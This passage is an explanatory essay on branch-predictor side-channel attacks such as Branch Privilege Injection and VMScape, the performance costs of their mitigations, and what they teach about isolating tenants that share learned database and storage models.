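Enhanced IBRS avoids the overhead of clearing the predictor by recording each prediction's privilege level. A program can keep using what the predictor has learned about it, while the kernel ignores those entries.

Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi (2025), in *Branch Privilege Injection*, found that recent Intel processors can label a prediction with the wrong privilege level. The predictor receives a branch's outcome and the current privilege level separately, and slightly late. If the processor enters the kernel in the meantime, the predictor can record an ordinary program's training as the kernel's. The same kind of delay can let a prediction survive an IBPB, or pass from a virtual machine into the software that manages it.

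The exploit by Rüegge and colleagues worked on six generations of Intel processors running up-to-date Linux. On one of them, it read kernel memory at 5.6 kilobytes per second.

Intel fixed the fault with a microcode update. Intel's *Branch Privilege Injection* (2025) reports that performance on standard benchmarks stayed within the normal variation between runs. This is encouraging, but Intel ran the tests itself, and a standard benchmark may enter the kernel much less often than a busy server does.

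### VMScape: a boundary that nobody had labelled

A cloud provider runs each customer's operating system in a virtual machine, called a guest. On the host, part of the software that manages the guest runs in the kernel, and part may run as an ordinary program, such as QEMU. VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich also disclosed in 2025, targets the ordinary program. Existing defences protected the host's kernel from guests, and guests from one another, but they did not fully protect this program, whose memory may hold secrets such as disk-encryption keys.

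On AMD's Zen processors, the branch predictor cannot natively distinguish an ordinary program in a guest from one on the host. Even accurate labels don't help if they fail to separate the owners that need to be isolated from each other.

Linux now clears the predictor before control returns from a guest to the managing program. To limit the slowdown, the kernel records whether a processor has run a potentially hostile guest and normally clears the predictor only on the first return afterward, according to the Linux kernel documentation. The developers warn, in a description reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300*, that workloads that often switch between the guest and the managing program will slow down most.

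Gupta (2025), in *VMSCAPE optimization for BHI variant*, measured this on a recent Intel server processor by sending data between a guest and its host. Gupta, an Intel engineer, also tested a cheaper repair that clears only the record of the recent path and leaves the learned destinations alone. The table summarises seven tests for each way of connecting the guest to the network:

| Network connection | Full clearing, average change in speed | Full clearing, worst | Clearing path history only, average | Clearing path history only, worst |
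|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-mode | −4.9% | −12.5% | −1.2% | −3.7% |
| Bridge | −2.3% | −9.4% | −0.5% | −3.8% |
| Vhost | −1.6% | −4.3% | −0.2% | −2.2% |

User-mode networking passes all the data through the managing program, whereas vhost handles most of it in the host's kernel, so vhost causes fewer returns to that program and fewer clearings. The worst results for full clearing all came from guests with a single virtual processor; with four, it lost at most 3.7%. Clearing only the path history did worst in a test with four virtual processors and 16 connections, where it was no faster than full clearing.

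Differences of a few percentage points may be noise, since one test appeared to run 3.5% faster with full clearing. Linux Journal's *VMScape* gives a similar range of slowdowns, from about 1% for light workloads to 5% or more for those that do a lot of input and output.

Clearing only the path history works on processors where that history is the attack's only route. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* confirms that full clearing always works but alternatives may be faster on particular processors.

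### Training that comes from the victim

Labels and clearing work only if hostile training comes from the attacker's code. *Training Solo*, a 2025 paper from the VUSec group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, showed that an attacker can get the kernel's own code to do the training. The resulting predictions correctly carry the kernel's label, so separating predictions by owner cannot exclude them. Giving each tenant a separate query-optimiser model has a similar weakness, because one tenant can still distort another's training data by overloading the machine.

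Trujillo and Yan's 2026 attack exploits the gap between clearing the predictor and using it. Even when the kernel clears the predictor immediately before a branch, a few instructions have to run in between. An ordinary program can set a timer that interrupts the kernel during that gap and makes it run other code, which can retrain the predictor.

The attack read kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 2 processor with the latest defences, about a thousand times slower than Branch Privilege Injection. It still found the file of password hashes in five out of ten attempts, taking 18 minutes on average. Trujillo and Yan also caused mispredictions in the kernel on Intel processors but did not build a complete exploit there.

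One repair is to clear the predictor again after each interrupt. This looks workable on AMD, but on some Intel processors it could make the attack more reliable, because the attack depends on a consistent path history, which clearing provides. Blocking interrupts throughout the kernel instead would make the whole system less responsive. Blocking them only in the short gaps before protected branches might be feasible, but the slowdown is unclear because the kernel enters those gaps so often.

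MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* reports that AMD has released a patch, which users get by updating their operating system. Administrators may struggle to check whether they have it, because AMD's bulletin lists no kernel version or vulnerability number (The Hacker News, 2026). Intel does not consider a fix necessary.

Another attack exploits hostile training that remains after the code that produced it is deleted. Browsers, language runtimes and the Linux kernel all generate machine code as they run, then delete it and reuse the memory. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) found that predictions about the deleted code can survive and misdirect the processor when new code occupies the same memory. One exploit leaked 8 bytes per second from the Linux kernel. The kernel now clears the predictors on all cores when a program of the affected kind reuses an earlier one's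 memory, and it tries to avoid such reuse so that clearing is rarely needed.

Databases have the same problem when a customer leaves. Deleting the customer's rows does not remove their influence from a cardinality estimator or query optimiser already trained on them, so the operator also has to retrain the model without those rows.

### Choosing between clearing, partitioning and tagging

The history of branch predictors offers three basic options for isolating tenants that share a learned model. Designers can clear what the model has learned when the user changes, partition it so that each tenant has a separate share, or tag each piece of learned state with its owner.

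| Method | What it stops | What can get past it | What happens to learned history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing | Influence from before the clearing | Training after it, or by someone using the model at the same time | Everyone loses it, including honest users |
| Partitioning | Influence from one partition on another | Misleading training within a partition | Each tenant keeps it, but learns from less data or has less space |
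| Tagging | Use of state that belongs to someone else | Tags that are late, wrong or too broad | Everyone keeps it |

Tagging preserves the most learned state, but it works only if that state can be separated into pieces. An entry in a branch target buffer records one destination, so the processor can tag the entry and ignore it when necessary. In a shared neural network such as Bao's, a tag on any parameter would have to list every tenant.

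Gupta's lower-overhead repair suggests the intermediate option of clearing a model's recent inputs but keeping its trained parameters. In LinnOS, for example, the kernel could discard its record of the last four completed requests when a different tenant sends a read. But this would also remove much of the information the prediction depends on. Nobody appears to have tested this option.

### Where the comparison with software fails

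A branch predictor learns from every branch, and a program may run millions of branches a second. Suppose that clearing the predictor causes 1,000 extra mispredictions, and that each wastes 20 cycles on a processor that runs at 3 billion cycles per second. Each clearing then wastes about 7 microseconds. The processor loses 0.7% of its time if the kernel clears the predictor 1,000 times a second, and 10% if the kernel clears it 15,000 times a second.

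Software models relearn far more slowly than branch predictors. LinnOS takes 15 to 20 minutes to retrain, so clearing its model once an hour would leave it out of use for at least a quarter of the time. Bao needs 100 results before it can train. If the database cleared them whenever a different tenant sent a query, a busy shared system might never collect enough. Gupta's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much performance a database would lose from clearing. They also combine the time the clearing command takes with the time lost to relearning, so they do not show how quickly even a branch predictor recovers.

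Partitioning is easier in software than in a branch predictor. A predictor occupies a fixed area of the chip, so dividing it leaves each program with less room, and the kernel cannot save one program's training and restore it later. A database can store a trained model for every tenant and load the right one when a query arrives.

Software can also close the gap that Trujillo and Yan exploited. A processor keeps updating its predictor while it runs, but a database can answer a query from a copy of the model that stays frozen until the query finishes.

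A wrong prediction can also do more harm in a branch predictor than in a learned index. The processor briefly runs the wrong code, which can read secrets, whereas a learned index only has to search longer. An operator may reasonably accept a 10% slowdown to protect the kernel's memory but refuse it to hide how a tenant's keys are distributed.
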